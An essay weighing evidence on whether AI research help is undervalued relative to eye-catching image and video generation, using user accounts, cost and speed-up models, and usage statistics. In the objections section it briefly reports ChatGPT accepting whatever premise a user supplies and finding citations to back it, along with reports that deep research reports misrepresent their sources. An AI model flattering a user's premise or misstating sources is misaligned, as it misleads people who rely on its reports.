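# Are AI systems more useful for research than for eye-catching generation? The evidence, and how to evaluate research help

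## The claim and the terms it depends on

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, most people have met artificial intelligence as a chatbot that writes text or as a generator of pictures and video. Some users and researchers think its most valuable use is helping with research, such as finding sources, analysing data, writing code for experiments and checking arguments. They say this help gets too little credit because it is hard to score and can't be shown in a ten-second clip. Critics reply that the help is oversold, or that the contrast with pictures and programs is false.

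### Language models, agents and deep research systems

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing until it is good at predicting what comes next, then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Without outside sources, the model composes its answer from what it learned in training, which may be out of date or wrong. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all run on such models.

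An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine, a collection of files or a program that runs code. Anthropic's engineers describe agents as models "using tools in a loop", a definition the programmer Simon Willison quoted with approval on his blog. The model writes a request, such as a web search. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the text the model is working from. The model then makes another request or gives its answer.

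A deep research system is an agent that searches many sources and returns a report with citations. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce the design to three actions: search the web, fetch a page, and stop. A search returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short extracts, and a fetch returns the content of one page. The agent chooses each action based on the question and everything it has done and found so far. The pages it gathers form a pool of evidence, D, and the report r is a function of the question q and that pool: r = f(q, D). Yu, Tang and colleagues say a good report must rest on the evidence in D, reconcile sources that disagree, and answer all of q. They use a separate term, deep search, for agents that look for one specific fact.

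### Research assistance and showpiece generation

Research assistance, or research help, means AI support for any step of an inquiry. The inquiry need not be academic. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, divide scholarly work into eight stages, which run from ideas, literature review, experiments and figures through writing to peer review, revision and publicity. A plainer list covers everyday inquiry as well:

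- Forming a question: someone who sleeps badly and suspects coffee asks a model to turn the suspicion into something a study could answer.
- Finding sources: a family historian asks where the crew lists of a Victorian steamer might survive.
- Reading sources: a tenant uploads a sixty-page lease and asks which clauses deal with repairs.
- Gathering data: the secretary of a running club has a model copy the times from forty photographed result sheets into a spreadsheet.
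- Analysing data: a café owner asks whether takings fall on wet days, and by how much.
- Coding: a student who cannot program gets a script that merges two hundred survey files.
- Checking: a school governor pastes in the argument for a budget cut and asks for its weakest step.
- Writing up: a nurse turns the notes of a ward audit into two pages for colleagues.

Showpiece generation means producing output meant to impress at a glance. Examples include a film clip of a dragon over London, or a browser game that a model writes from one sentence and someone posts as a demonstration. Showpieces can be clever and fun, and much of their appeal is that viewers can judge them in a few seconds without knowing how they were made.

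### Three claims in one

The opinion that research help is undervalued combines three claims, about worth, attention and measurement. The first is that research help does people more good than showpieces do. The second is that people notice, discuss and promote it less than it deserves. The third is that its value is harder to establish than the value of a picture or a small program.

Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. Research help could be worth more than showpieces and still get all the attention it deserves, if companies market it hard and people use it every day. It could also be neglected but worth little, or very hard to measure and worth nothing.

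People who claim that the value of research help is large but hard to measure also need to explain how they know it is large. Most of them cite their own experience using AI.

### The case from daily use

Willison wrote in *AI assisted search-based research actually works now* (2025) that for two and a half years, the feature he had most wanted from language models was the ability to do search-based research for him. The first products, in early 2023, made up details that weren't in the search results. By April 2025 he judged that the newer ones had become useful. He credited models that search while they reason, so they can weigh what a search finds before they answer. In his favourite example, one of his tools depended on a software library that Google was phasing out. From his phone, he pasted the code into ChatGPT and asked it to identify the replacement, look up its documentation and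 port the tool. ChatGPT did this in 21 seconds, and the new version ran perfectly.

Willison concluded that such systems were now usable as research assistants without a check on every statement. He still expected mistakes, and thought he might skip his own fact-checking only for lower-stakes tasks. He also reported that he had not yet spotted an invented fact, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because he was starting to check less. The ported code is better evidence because he could run it.

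Five months later, in *GPT-5 Thinking in ChatGPT (aka Research Goblin) is shockingly good at search* (2025), he described giving the model any question that occurred to him. It used Starbucks' own allergen guide to determine whether the chain sells cake pops in Britain. When he asked about the vaults behind a restaurant on Exeter quay, it identified an archaeological report from 2000 that was not online and drafted an email requesting the drawings. It also added a map he hadn't asked for, which showed only three crosses on an almost empty chart. He thought it nearly always did better than he could by hand in the same time. He nicknamed it "Research Goblin" because he found it industrious but "not entirely trustworthy".

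Sethi writes in *Using LLMs for web search* that the internet is full of talk about programming with language models but has very little about searching with them, though search is one of Sethi's two main uses for them. Claude typically spends five to ten minutes on a question and looks at about a hundred pages; one question took almost seventeen minutes and 550 sources. Sethi then skims Claude's report for its structure, opens the links and closes the report. Sethi complains that the prose is bloated and often misrepresents the sources it cites, but values the links: personal sites that nobody has updated in twenty years, lecture notes, columns from defunct magazines, pages that an ordinary search engine would never have brought up. Sethi fetches pages that have gone offline from the Internet Archive.

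Yu and colleagues list the fault Sethi finds in the reports among the typical errors of deep research systems. They call it synthesis hallucination, in which the model fills a gap in the evidence with material from its training. Sethi gets around it by routinely opening the links. Used this way, the reports are a very good way to find sources, which is much less than the products promise but still part of the reason Sethi pays for a subscription.

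Sethi came to this view reluctantly. *ChatGPT is not a reliable source of information* (2025) began as an attack on people who use chatbots in place of search engines, and Sethi found several examples in which ordinary search gave better answers. But when Sethi searched for critical essays on Alain-Fournier's novel *The Lost Estate*, the handful of good ones were buried among paid summaries and study notes for sale. A deep research tool returned the same essays directly. Sethi did not continue the attack after that, but still refuses to trust an answer without verifying it.

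In *AI Academic Search and the Missing Middle of Literature Discovery*, the librarian Aaron Tay argues that librarians might overlook good AI search tools because they tend to judge them by one of two standards. One is the needs of undergraduates, who want a few decent sources for an essay and can get them from almost any database. The other is the systematic review, which tries to find all the evidence on a question through a search that others can repeat. AI search does not meet that standard. Tay thinks the better AI tools are strongest for ordinary literature reviews, which fall between the two and require a researcher with limited time to find the most relevant papers quickly. He relies on his own tests and on the enthusiasm of doctoral students and faculty, which is stronger evidence that researchers like the tools than that the tools improve their reviews.

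Whether research help is neglected depends on whose attention one counts. When OpenAI released a new version of its video generator Sora in autumn 2025, Griffin (2025), in *Our AI leaders promised us cures for diseases and even computer gods*, complained that the public was getting "slop" instead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered similar criticism in a post reported by the Ukrainian news site Mezha. He wrote that the company needs capital mostly for AI "that can do science", and that it is also nice to show people new technology and make them smile. In *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, an interview with the venture capital firm a16z, he said the AI scientist was the prospect that excited him most and that Sora would get only a small part of the company's computing power.

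If Altman is right about his own budget, investors and laboratories are not neglecting research. But he was talking about machines that make discoveries, which are different from a tool that helps a tenant find the right clause. On that simpler kind of help, Sethi could not tell whether the large providers, except Perplexity, took their search products seriously, and had seen no changes to those products since launch.

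### Objections to the case

Some critics doubt that AI systems are especially useful for research. Piaskowski (2025), in *Generative AI for Scientists*, put the gain from AI help with programming at "maybe 5% (who knows?)" and called the technology wildly overhyped for science. Piaskowski, a statistician, thought the models were best at helping amateurs with simple tasks outside their own field, such as editing video with software that transcribes a recording and lets the user cut the film by deleting lines of the transcript. On this account, AI helps more with making a video than with doing science, which is nearly the opposite of the claim.

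The 5% was an avowed guess from January 2025, before the tools that changed Willison's mind. In March 2026, the machine learning researcher Colin Raffel described in *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse* how a small Gemini model wrote, debugged and launched a set of experiments in fifteen minutes for less than a dollar. The work would have taken him or a student a day or two. This is only one job, and Raffel knew exactly what to ask for, but it makes 5% look far too low for work of that type. Another of Piaskowski's complaints still holds. When a scientist boasted of uploading data to ChatGPT and letting it do the analysis, Piaskowski answered that scientists must know and supervise the statistical model behind their results. They still have that duty when the AI is stronger.

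Ben Stolovitz raises a different worry in a passage from his essay *How I use AI* that Willison posted in November 2025. He uses language models as "secondary librarians" and says they reliably find articles and papers that his own first searches miss, but he still distrusts them. So much has been written on every subject that an honest search can find support for almost any position, and in his experience ChatGPT accepts whatever premise he gives it and supplies the citations.

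Sethi's remedy does not answer this objection. A reader who opens every link will catch a misquoted source, but will not learn about sources the search left out because they supported the opposite conclusion. Asking a better question helps somewhat. Mike Caulfield, who teaches people how to judge online information, recommends follow-ups such as asking for the evidence for and against a claim, in advice that Willison shared in September 2025. But the user has to think of asking, and people who are sure of their premise seldom do.

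Raffel accepts that AI helps with research but worries about how researchers will use it. He cynically describes much machine learning research as middling papers with a decent chance of publication, which language models make easier to produce. He expected these papers to overwhelm conferences, and prospective students were already sending him drafts that he suspected a model had produced from idea to text. Kong and colleagues put the cost of a fully automated paper as low as $15, and found that at every stage of research AI produces plausible output faster than anyone can show it to be correct. Time saved is therefore a poor measure of the value of AI's help. Raffel would rather researchers spent the saved time on bolder projects and proper peer review, where an agent could rerun a paper's experiments and look for missing comparisons, which human reviewers almost never have time to do.

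There is also a case for eye-catching generation. Altman defended Sora on the grounds that people need "some fun and joy and delight", that society should see early what video models can do, and that such models may help research towards more general AI. OpenAI had announced by April 2026 that it would discontinue Sora, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026), but that doesn't mean the pleasure it gave was worthless. And most generation of text, code and images isn't meant to be eye-catching. People use it to write to customers, fix payroll software and illustrate lesson plans. Counting all of that as eye-catching generation, and then concluding that research help is more valuable, would settle the question by definition.

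Research help and eye-catching generation can overlap, as an example from mathematics shows. In 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that a model had "found" the solution to one of the problems left behind by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* points out that the solution had already been published. The researchers had presented a literature search, one of the plainest forms of research help, as a feat. Mathematicians valued the search for its own sake. By early 2026, AI had helped mark about a hundred Erdős problems as solved in a few months, mostly by finding old results, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*

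Since then, models have proved important new theorems, and AI labs present these proofs much as they would a new video generator. Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian and anthropologist of computing at Leiden University, complained in June 2026 of "a flashy promotional video" from a company that did not disclose its methods, prompts or computing costs. New Savanna's *Mathematicians are concerned that exploitation by the AI industry threatens the long-term* (2026) reproduces his remarks from the *New York Times*. The claim about attention therefore can't apply to research in general, but it may hold for routine work such as searching, cleaning and checking.

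### Counting by purpose

Writing, code and pictures can each serve either research or eye-catching generation. Kong and colleagues include figures, slides and videos among the stages of research because scientists use them to explain what they found. Sorting outputs by purpose is therefore sounder than sorting them by type, which would group a chart of trial results with the dragon over London.

| Output | Research help | Showpiece | Neither |
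|---|---|---|---|
| Text | A summary of twelve drug trials for a patient's family | A pirate's sonnet that someone posts for laughs | A reply to a customer |
| Code | A script that merges survey files | A one-prompt game that someone posts as a demonstration | A payroll program |
| Image or video | A chart of results, or an animation that explains them | A dragon over London | A shop's product photograph |

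Much AI use falls in the "neither" column, and the claim about worth does not cover it. The claim compares research help with showpieces, so evidence that AI speeds up customer service does not support either side.

The rule is hard to apply because an output does not show its purpose. A request for forty lines of Python may come from a biologist or from someone building a web shop, and anyone sorting a log of such requests has to guess. Some outputs also serve two purposes. A new proof counts as research help even when its makers use it as advertising, because it answers a question that mathematicians were asking, while a video promoting the proof counts as a showpiece. A paper that a student has an AI system write to lengthen a list of publications is harder to classify, because it looks like research but its purpose is to impress.

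## Why help with research is harder to value than a finished picture or program

The purpose of an output also determines who can judge it. Someone who posts a video of a dragon over London wants to impress people, so the video succeeds if viewers are delighted, even if the dragon's flight is physically impossible. A game generated from one prompt is nearly as easy to judge, since anyone can play it for a minute and find out whether it works.

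A literature review is meant to report what a body of research contains. A reader sees at once whether it is fluent and well organised, but a bad review can be both. To tell whether it is complete, the reader has to know which papers belong in it, and someone who knows that hardly needs the review. For most people who ask for one, a literature review is much like what economists call a credence good, something whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it. Car repairs are the usual example, because a driver whose car now runs well still can't tell whether the garage needed to replace the part.

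Some research results are easy to check but hard to value, because an outsider can confirm that a calculation is correct without knowing whether it was worth doing. In *Claude-shaped science* (2026), the physicist Matthew Schwartz describes building a toolkit for exact calculations with Claude. Claude then found uses for the same calculations in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. These connections were often correct but of little scientific interest until Schwartz worked with specialists to steer the toolkit towards questions that mattered in their fields.

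Experts can also disagree about what a piece of work is worth because they judge it against different aims. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) retells one such case. Scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million chemistry simulations to build a predictive model, and used it to look for materials that could capture carbon dioxide from the air. Critics said the candidates had trouble binding the gas, and one wished the team had "computed a bit less and thought a bit more". A member of the team replied that they had wanted to try out techniques and find new problems, and had not set out to identify materials conclusively.

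The value of research help can also take a long time to become clear. In the experiment behind Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), social scientists with a coding agent had started 14% more empirical projects than a control group after six months, but had not submitted or posted more papers. It could take years to find out whether the extra projects are valuable.

Some research help is easier to judge. Willison could run his ported code, a computer can check a formal proof, and the running club's secretary can compare a few copied times with the photographs. Programs can also be hard to judge, since one that makes a payroll mistake only in a rare tax case will look fine for months. Work is hard to judge when a bad result looks like a good one, as with many searches, summaries and analyses.

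### The net benefit of AI help

One way to value AI help with a task is to count everything in hours:

net benefit = T − P − C − (f × R) − (e × L)

- T is the time the task would take by hand.
- P is the time that prompting takes, including second attempts to explain the task.
- C is the checking cost, the time a person spends verifying and repairing the output before relying on it.
- f is the chance that the check shows the output to be useless, and R is the time it takes to redo the work.
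- e is the chance that an error gets past the check, and L is what that error costs later.

A hypothetical researcher has survey files that would take four hours to clean and merge by hand (all figures here are illustrative). She spends 15 minutes telling an agent what she wants and an hour checking the result. Three times in ten, the result is useless and she does the job herself. One time in twenty, it looks fine but the codes for two countries are swapped, and she later loses a 40-hour week redoing an analysis based on it.

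| Cost of using AI | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | | 0.25 |
| Checking | | 1.00 |
| Redoing failures by hand | 30% × 4 h | 1.20 |
| **Total before undetected errors** | | **2.45** |
| Undetected errors | 5% × 40 h | 2.00 |
| **Total** | | **4.45** |

AI saves her 1.55 hours per job before counting undetected errors, but she loses 0.45 hours per job after counting them. She would break even if about 3.9% of jobs contained an undetected error.

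She is unlikely to notice the loss. The agent seems to save her 2.75 hours on 70 jobs out of 100 and loses her 1.25 hours on each of the other 30. In a survey, she would report the average gain of 1.55 hours per job. The five bad merges are among the 70 apparent successes, and if one comes to light months later, she may not trace it back to the agent.

More checking doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a second hour would catch four of the five hidden errors, and she then redoes those jobs by hand too. Her total becomes 4.01 hours, about the same as doing the job without AI. But if she stops checking, all 35 bad results in a hundred get through, and at 40 hours each, the average time per job rises to 14.25 hours.

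The answer changes when mistakes do little harm. If an undetected error sets her back two hours, she spends 2.55 hours per job with checking and 0.95 without it. So Willison's idea that he might skip his own fact-checking for lower-stakes tasks is sensible, provided he judges the stakes correctly. The same reasoning explains why pictures are easy to value. Nine in ten attempts at the dragon may be ugly, but each takes a minute, checking it takes seconds, and an unnoticed flaw does no harm.

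In the model, e should count only the errors that AI adds, because people also make mistakes when they work by hand. If the researcher would have mixed up the codes one time in twenty herself, doing the job by hand takes her six hours on average once those mistakes are counted, and AI again saves her 1.55 hours.

The other correction concerns T, the time a task takes by hand. Nobody was going to spend an hour finding out whether Starbucks sells cake pops in Britain. Suppose the answer is worth ten minutes of someone's time, prompting and checking take three minutes, and the search fails three times in ten, after which the person gives up. The average gain is 0.7 × 10 − 3 = 4 minutes, so crediting AI with the full hour greatly exaggerates it. T is just as uninformative for a student who cannot program, because she could not have written the script in any amount of time. When people would not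 or could not do a task by hand, its value to them has to replace T, and that value is much harder to estimate.

Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 provides some evidence about the size of these terms. Claude's success rate fell as the time a person would need for the task rose, so the tasks with the largest potential savings also failed most often. Counting the failures roughly halved the company's forecast of productivity gains, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. The transcripts are from November 2025 and models have improved a great deal since, so the failure rates are out of date. The method also leaves out e, because Claude judged from each transcript whether the task had succeeded, and a transcript can't include a mistake that somebody discovers later.

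Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that academic scientists followed up on ChatGPT's output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request took more expertise. Follow-ups were requests for clarification, checks or revision, so the figure leaves out time that scientists spent checking on their own. The Scientist's *Early Verdicts on Claude Science* reports that early users of Anthropic's research product had to check carefully for its occasional mistakes. At their request, Anthropic added a button that makes the system review its own output sceptically, which noticeably improved its accuracy. A tool like that lowers both f and e while taking little time, unlike a second hour of human checking.

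AI can slow people down without their knowing it. The evaluation group METR measured such a slowdown among experienced programmers in a randomised experiment in 2025.

### The bottleneck rule

Even a large saving on one task may do little for a whole project. Computer scientists call the rule Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who was writing about the limits of computers with many processors. If a stage takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, its share shrinks to p/s and everything else takes as long as before. For two stages:

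overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p₁ − p₂ + p₁/s₁ + p₂/s₂)

According to estimates in Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), data analysis takes 27.6% of scientists' research time and writing takes 16.0%. If AI made analysis five times faster and writing three times faster, research would take about 67% as long as before (0.564 + 0.055 + 0.053), so it would go about 1.5 times faster. If both stages became instant, the other 56.4% of the work would remain, so research could go at most about 1.8 times faster.

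Any estimate of a speed-up has to count the time spent on checking and failures. The time for the survey job in the table fell from 4 hours to 2.45, which is 1.6 times faster, not counting the effect of undetected errors. If AI helped that much with all analysis and writing, research overall would go only 1.2 times faster.

*Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, explains that the time shares exclude the 63.4% of working hours that scientists spend on teaching, reviewing and other duties. A 1.5-fold speed-up of research therefore frees about 12% of a scientist's total working hours. The shares are also rough, because they come from a dataset that researchers built with a language model.

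*Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that gathering data takes the largest share of research time, 28.6%. Much of that work is physical. If AI made everything else instant and left data gathering as it is, research would go 3.5 times faster. That would transform science, but it is still a limit. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026) reports that scientists use AI heavily but that it helps less in the laboratory. Chip design is similar. According to Oettl's slides, *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (2026), AI lays out circuits in hours instead of months, but finding questions and ideas and testing the chips remain the bottleneck.

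Economists apply the same arithmetic to whole economies. Agrawal and colleagues report Charles Jones's calculation that automating all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 50%, since 1 ÷ (1 − ⅓) = 1.5.

The rule holds only if the mix of work stays the same, and scientists may change it. An economist whose analysis now takes almost no time can choose projects that use data already online and finish far more of them than the rule allows. Whether that is a gain depends on how good those projects are compared with the ones she dropped.

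### An economic model of research

Agrawal and colleagues build their own model from four stages: finding a question, finding an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. Their running example is the search for a drug that binds to a faulty protein. New results per scientist are a product:

output per scientist = α × (βA) × γ × δ

Here α is the chance that the team comes up with a question in a given period, and A is the stock of existing ideas. βA is the chance of finding a usable new idea, γ is the chance that a proposed design passes its test, and δ is the number of tests a scientist can run per unit of time.

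The term βA comes from treating a new idea as a combination of old ones. Fifty ideas can combine in 2⁵⁰ − 1 ways, more than a million billion, which is too many to search. The assumption is that a team can search only (ln 2) × A combinations, where A is the number of old ideas. For fifty ideas, that is about 35 combinations. Each has a small chance of working, so the chance that one of them does is roughly proportional to A. The factor β measures how well the team chooses which combinations to search.

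AI can raise any of the four terms, but Agrawal and colleagues expect the largest gains from γ in fields with plenty of data. If a better model raises the chance that a candidate molecule works from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the team needs a hundred tests per success instead of a thousand, and output per scientist rises tenfold. A tenfold gain from one stage is consistent with the bottleneck rule because scientists in this model spend their time only on tests, and better designs reduce the number of tests needed.

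The value of more questions and ideas depends on whether a team can test them. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl assume that the team always has enough people to test everything it thinks of, although they warned in an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2024), that the gains from AI might not come without significant investment in testing capacity. Real laboratories have queues, and the scientists whom Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed for Google in *AI in Science* (2026) reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. A chatbot that suggests fifty hypotheses in an afternoon may therefore add very little, even though it makes a better demonstration than a tool that saves months by picking the right one out of fifty.

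The model also depends on human judgment, defined as the ability to discern and evaluate the significance of actual and possible states of the world, and assumes that people will keep an advantage in it for about ten years. One of the illustrations given is already out of date. In early 2026 the best systems solved 54.2% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which ask the solver to work out a rule from a few examples, compared with 60% for an individual person. By November an OpenAI model had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The assumption may still hold, because choosing a research question takes more than solving puzzles, but it now needs other support.

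### Producing more and understanding less

Measuring time and output doesn't show whether anyone understands the results. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that AI can make scientists believe they understand more about the world than they do, and that science may enter a phase "in which we produce more but understand less".

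Messeri, an anthropologist, and Crockett, a psychologist, describe four roles that scientists imagine for AI. The Oracle reads and summarises the literature, the Surrogate stands in for human participants or other sources of data, the Quant analyses datasets too large for people, and the Arbiter reviews papers. All four are meant to overcome human limits such as bias and lack of time, which can lead scientists to trust AI as a colleague. People already mistake their colleagues' understanding for their own. In one experiment, participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well reported understanding it better themselves. Other studies found that people also overestimated their understanding after searching the internet for explanations, and that students did so after answering test questions with AI.

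Messeri and Crockett expect three illusions in science:

- Explanatory depth: a scientist whose model predicts something with 97% accuracy thinks she can explain it.
- Exploratory breadth: researchers think they are testing every plausible hypothesis when they are testing the ones that suit AI tools.
- Objectivity: they think AI has no point of view, or has all of them, when it has those of its developers and training data.

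They compare the result to a field planted with a single crop, which is efficient until a pest arrives.

If they are right, the net benefit is lower than it looks. People who overrate their understanding will also overrate their ability to check, so they will check less and miss more errors. The harm would also extend beyond the user, because everyone loses something when science narrows, and estimates of time saved don't include that loss.

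The evidence for this is indirect. The experiments tested online participants and students, and Messeri and Crockett list it as an open question whether expertise protects scientists from such illusions. They accept that the risk may be low for routine tasks and for work within a scientist's own expertise, such as code the scientist could have written given enough time. These cover much everyday research help, but Messeri and Crockett add that competent users can still crowd out other kinds of research by producing more.

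Agrawal and colleagues make a more favourable comparison, between AI and the microscope. Following the philosopher Ian Hacking, they point out that people had to learn through practice to tell what was really in a specimen from artefacts of the preparation or the instrument. They expect scientists to learn to use AI in the same way. The comparison holds for a program that finds patterns in data. It holds less well for a chatbot because, unlike a microscope, a chatbot can write a persuasive account of what its user is seeing.

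They also describe a case in which AI widened the range of hypotheses. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) knew that a defendant's appearance helps to predict whether an American judge will detain them before trial, but not which features matter. Their algorithm altered mug shots step by step to raise the predicted chance of release. People then compared the original and altered pictures and named the difference, which turned the algorithm's pattern into a claim that anyone can understand and test. They named "well-groomed", which is unsurprising, and "full-faced", which a person looking through thousands of photographs would probably have missed.

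Gans, in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, suggests that the narrowing may be temporary. In his economic model, scientists ignore weak AI. When AI is moderately capable, they "work to the AI" and choose problems within its range, which makes their research less novel. Only when it is advanced enough do they clearly take on more novel questions. So Messeri and Crockett could have been right about the tools of 2024 but wrong about later ones. Gans's result is theoretical, though, and can't be used to determine which stage any particular field has reached. According to Ryu's summary in *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) have a more pessimistic model, in which dependence on AI weakens people's reasons to learn and erodes collective knowledge over time.

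### Does hard to measure mean undervalued?

People who think research help is undervalued usually argue that its benefits are hard to measure and that people overlook what they cannot measure, so they must be overlooking a lot of value. This argument has some merit. Agrawal and colleagues note a concern that AI benchmarks favour tasks a machine does alone over tasks in which it helps a person, possibly because help is harder to test. If so, developers who aim for high scores would put less effort into building systems that help people.

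But studies can miss harm as easily as benefit. No study records the benefit to a family historian who finds a crew list she would never have found by hand, or the harm to the researcher with the swapped country codes. These cases don't show whether unrecorded benefits or unrecorded harms are more common. Anthropic's forecast fell by half when the company counted failures, so the first estimate, which left them out, had overstated the value of the help.

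*People do not understand how LLMs can/cannot help them* (2025), by the computer scientist Ehud Reiter, gives the argument better support. Reiter met a student who was struggling with an obscure software library and had not realised that GPT could help, and a humanities researcher who did not know that large models can work with Aramaic. He blames media, gurus and technology companies that would rather attract attention than educate people. The student and the researcher undervalued research help because they didn't know it existed, not because it was hard to measure.

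Reiter also met someone who thought AI could replace doctors because it had done well on diagnostic tests, and a lawyer who swung between thinking that language models could do almost anything in law and thinking that they couldn't be trusted with any of it. So the people he spoke to both overestimated and underestimated AI. These conversations date from March 2025, and people have had far more practice since then. He suggests that people try a model on a small task of their own, but warns that this won't reveal how often the model makes things up.

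To show that people undervalue research help, someone would have to ask them how much time they expect it to save, measure how much it does save after subtracting any time lost to later errors, and find that it saves more than they expected. The same test could show that they overvalue it.

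## What people use AI for: information, writing, images and video

AI companies keep records of what people ask for, so it is easier to measure how often people use AI for each purpose than how useful the help is. In these records, people ask chatbots for information and advice far more often than for pictures, though requests for pictures are growing quickly. The categories in the records don't match the distinction between research help and eye-catching generation.

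### What people ask ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, analyzed one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Software removed personal details, and a language model then sorted each message into one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context because a message like "10 more" is unclear by itself. Nobody on the team read the messages. To test the sorting, the researchers compared the model's choices with people's on a public set of conversations from another chatbot, and the two correlated highly.

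Chatterji and colleagues grouped the categories into seven topics. By July 2025, practical guidance made up about 29% of messages, seeking information 24%, writing 24%, and multimedia just over 7%. They distinguish practical guidance from seeking information by whether the answer depends on who is asking. A runner who wants the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon is seeking information, while one who wants a training plan for her fitness level is asking for practical guidance.

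OpenAI has continued the series as OpenAI Signals, which now covers a million messages a month. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the October 2026 release, in which practical guidance was still the largest topic in September 2026, at 28.1%. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) puts seeking information at about one message in five, roughly level with writing.

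The table gives these shares, with examples of how each topic could include both research help and showpieces.

| Topic | Share, September 2026 | Possible research help | Possible showpiece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28.1% | Explaining a statistical test to a student | An idea for a viral stunt |
| Writing | 21.4% | Summarising a long report | The pirate's sonnet |
| Seeking information | about 20% | Finding a ship's crew lists | Few, if any |
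| Images and other media | 8.8% | Reading a photographed result sheet | A picture of a dragon over London |
| Technical help | 4.6% | Analysing a survey | A one-prompt game |
| Chat, role play and unclear requests | about 17% | Few, if any | A comic dialogue to post online |

Requests for information outnumber requests involving images and other media by more than two to one. But the information category includes looking up recipes and things to buy, and many of those requests aren't research. The media category includes analysing pictures as well as making them. Google reports in *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) that one in five sessions with Gemini Live, its spoken chat feature, also use a live camera or a shared screen, often for home repairs or study. People who use a camera for home repairs want practical help rather than eye-catching images.

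If half of the media requests are for showpieces, which is a guess, then showpieces make up 4.4% of all messages. Research help would be more common than that if just over a fifth of the requests for information were part of an inquiry, even without counting research help in the other topics. That seems likely if an inquiry can be as small as finding out whether Starbucks sells cake pops in Britain. It is much less certain if only longer investigations count, because the records don't separate a quick question from a search through a hundred pages.

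Some of the research tasks people praise most are rare in these records. Over the year Chatterji and colleagues studied, data analysis made up only 0.4% of messages and programming 4.2%. Requests for tutoring or teaching made up 10.2%. About two thirds of the writing messages asked ChatGPT to edit, translate, summarise or otherwise change text the user had supplied.

The team also sorted messages by what the user wanted. About 49% were "asking" (seeking information or advice), 40% were "doing" (wanting ChatGPT to produce something) and 11% were "expressing" (neither). Research help can fall under "doing" as well as "asking", as when a student wants a script to merge her survey files. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it, and "doing" includes editing, coding and analysis.

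### Pictures are gaining

Images and other media rose from 2.0% of messages in July 2024 to 8.8% in September 2026, according to Rijo. In August 2026, OpenAI called this the fastest-growing use, and it already made up more than a tenth of messages in Brazil and Colombia. Much of the growth followed new products. When ChatGPT got a better image generator in spring 2025, media requests jumped, then fell partway back and settled at a higher level than before. Some people were presumably trying out the new feature, but many kept making pictures after the novelty wore off.

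Over the same 26 months, technical help, which matters for research because it includes programming, mathematics and data analysis, fell from 13.5% of requests to 4.6%. The number of technical requests still grew. In the original study, technical help went from 12% to about 5% of messages between July 2024 and July 2025, but ChatGPT's total number of messages grew more than fivefold, so technical requests roughly doubled. By the same calculation, media requests grew more than seventeenfold.

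Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may also have moved to other tools, such as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) explains that the Signals data exclude Codex and all accounts that organisations manage. The company says the data therefore probably understate business and technical use. For example, they don't include a biologist's use of a coding agent or her university's account to analyse her results. They also exclude pictures and videos that people make with other companies' generators, so they miss some use on both sides of the comparison.

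The shares also depend on the version of the data. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, notes that OpenAI restated earlier months when it enlarged the sample, so the new series doesn't exactly match the old one. The new series is the right one for measuring the change since 2024. The two series differ much too little to affect the main finding that information is a far more common topic than media.

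### Other chatbots and other samples

OpenAI chose the categories and published the results, so evidence from outside the company is useful. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, which members of an American research panel agreed to share. A language model assigned each conversation a main subject from a list of 28. Health was the most common, at 10.2%, ahead of work and making images. People asked a question in four in five of the health conversations, and asked ChatGPT to write or produce something in only 6%.

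The Rutgers team also reports a much higher figure for health, 22%, from a classifier that checked every conversation for any health content and counted emotional support as health. Both figures are reasonable, but they measure slightly different things. Changing the sorting rule can more than double a topic's share, so small differences between studies mean little.

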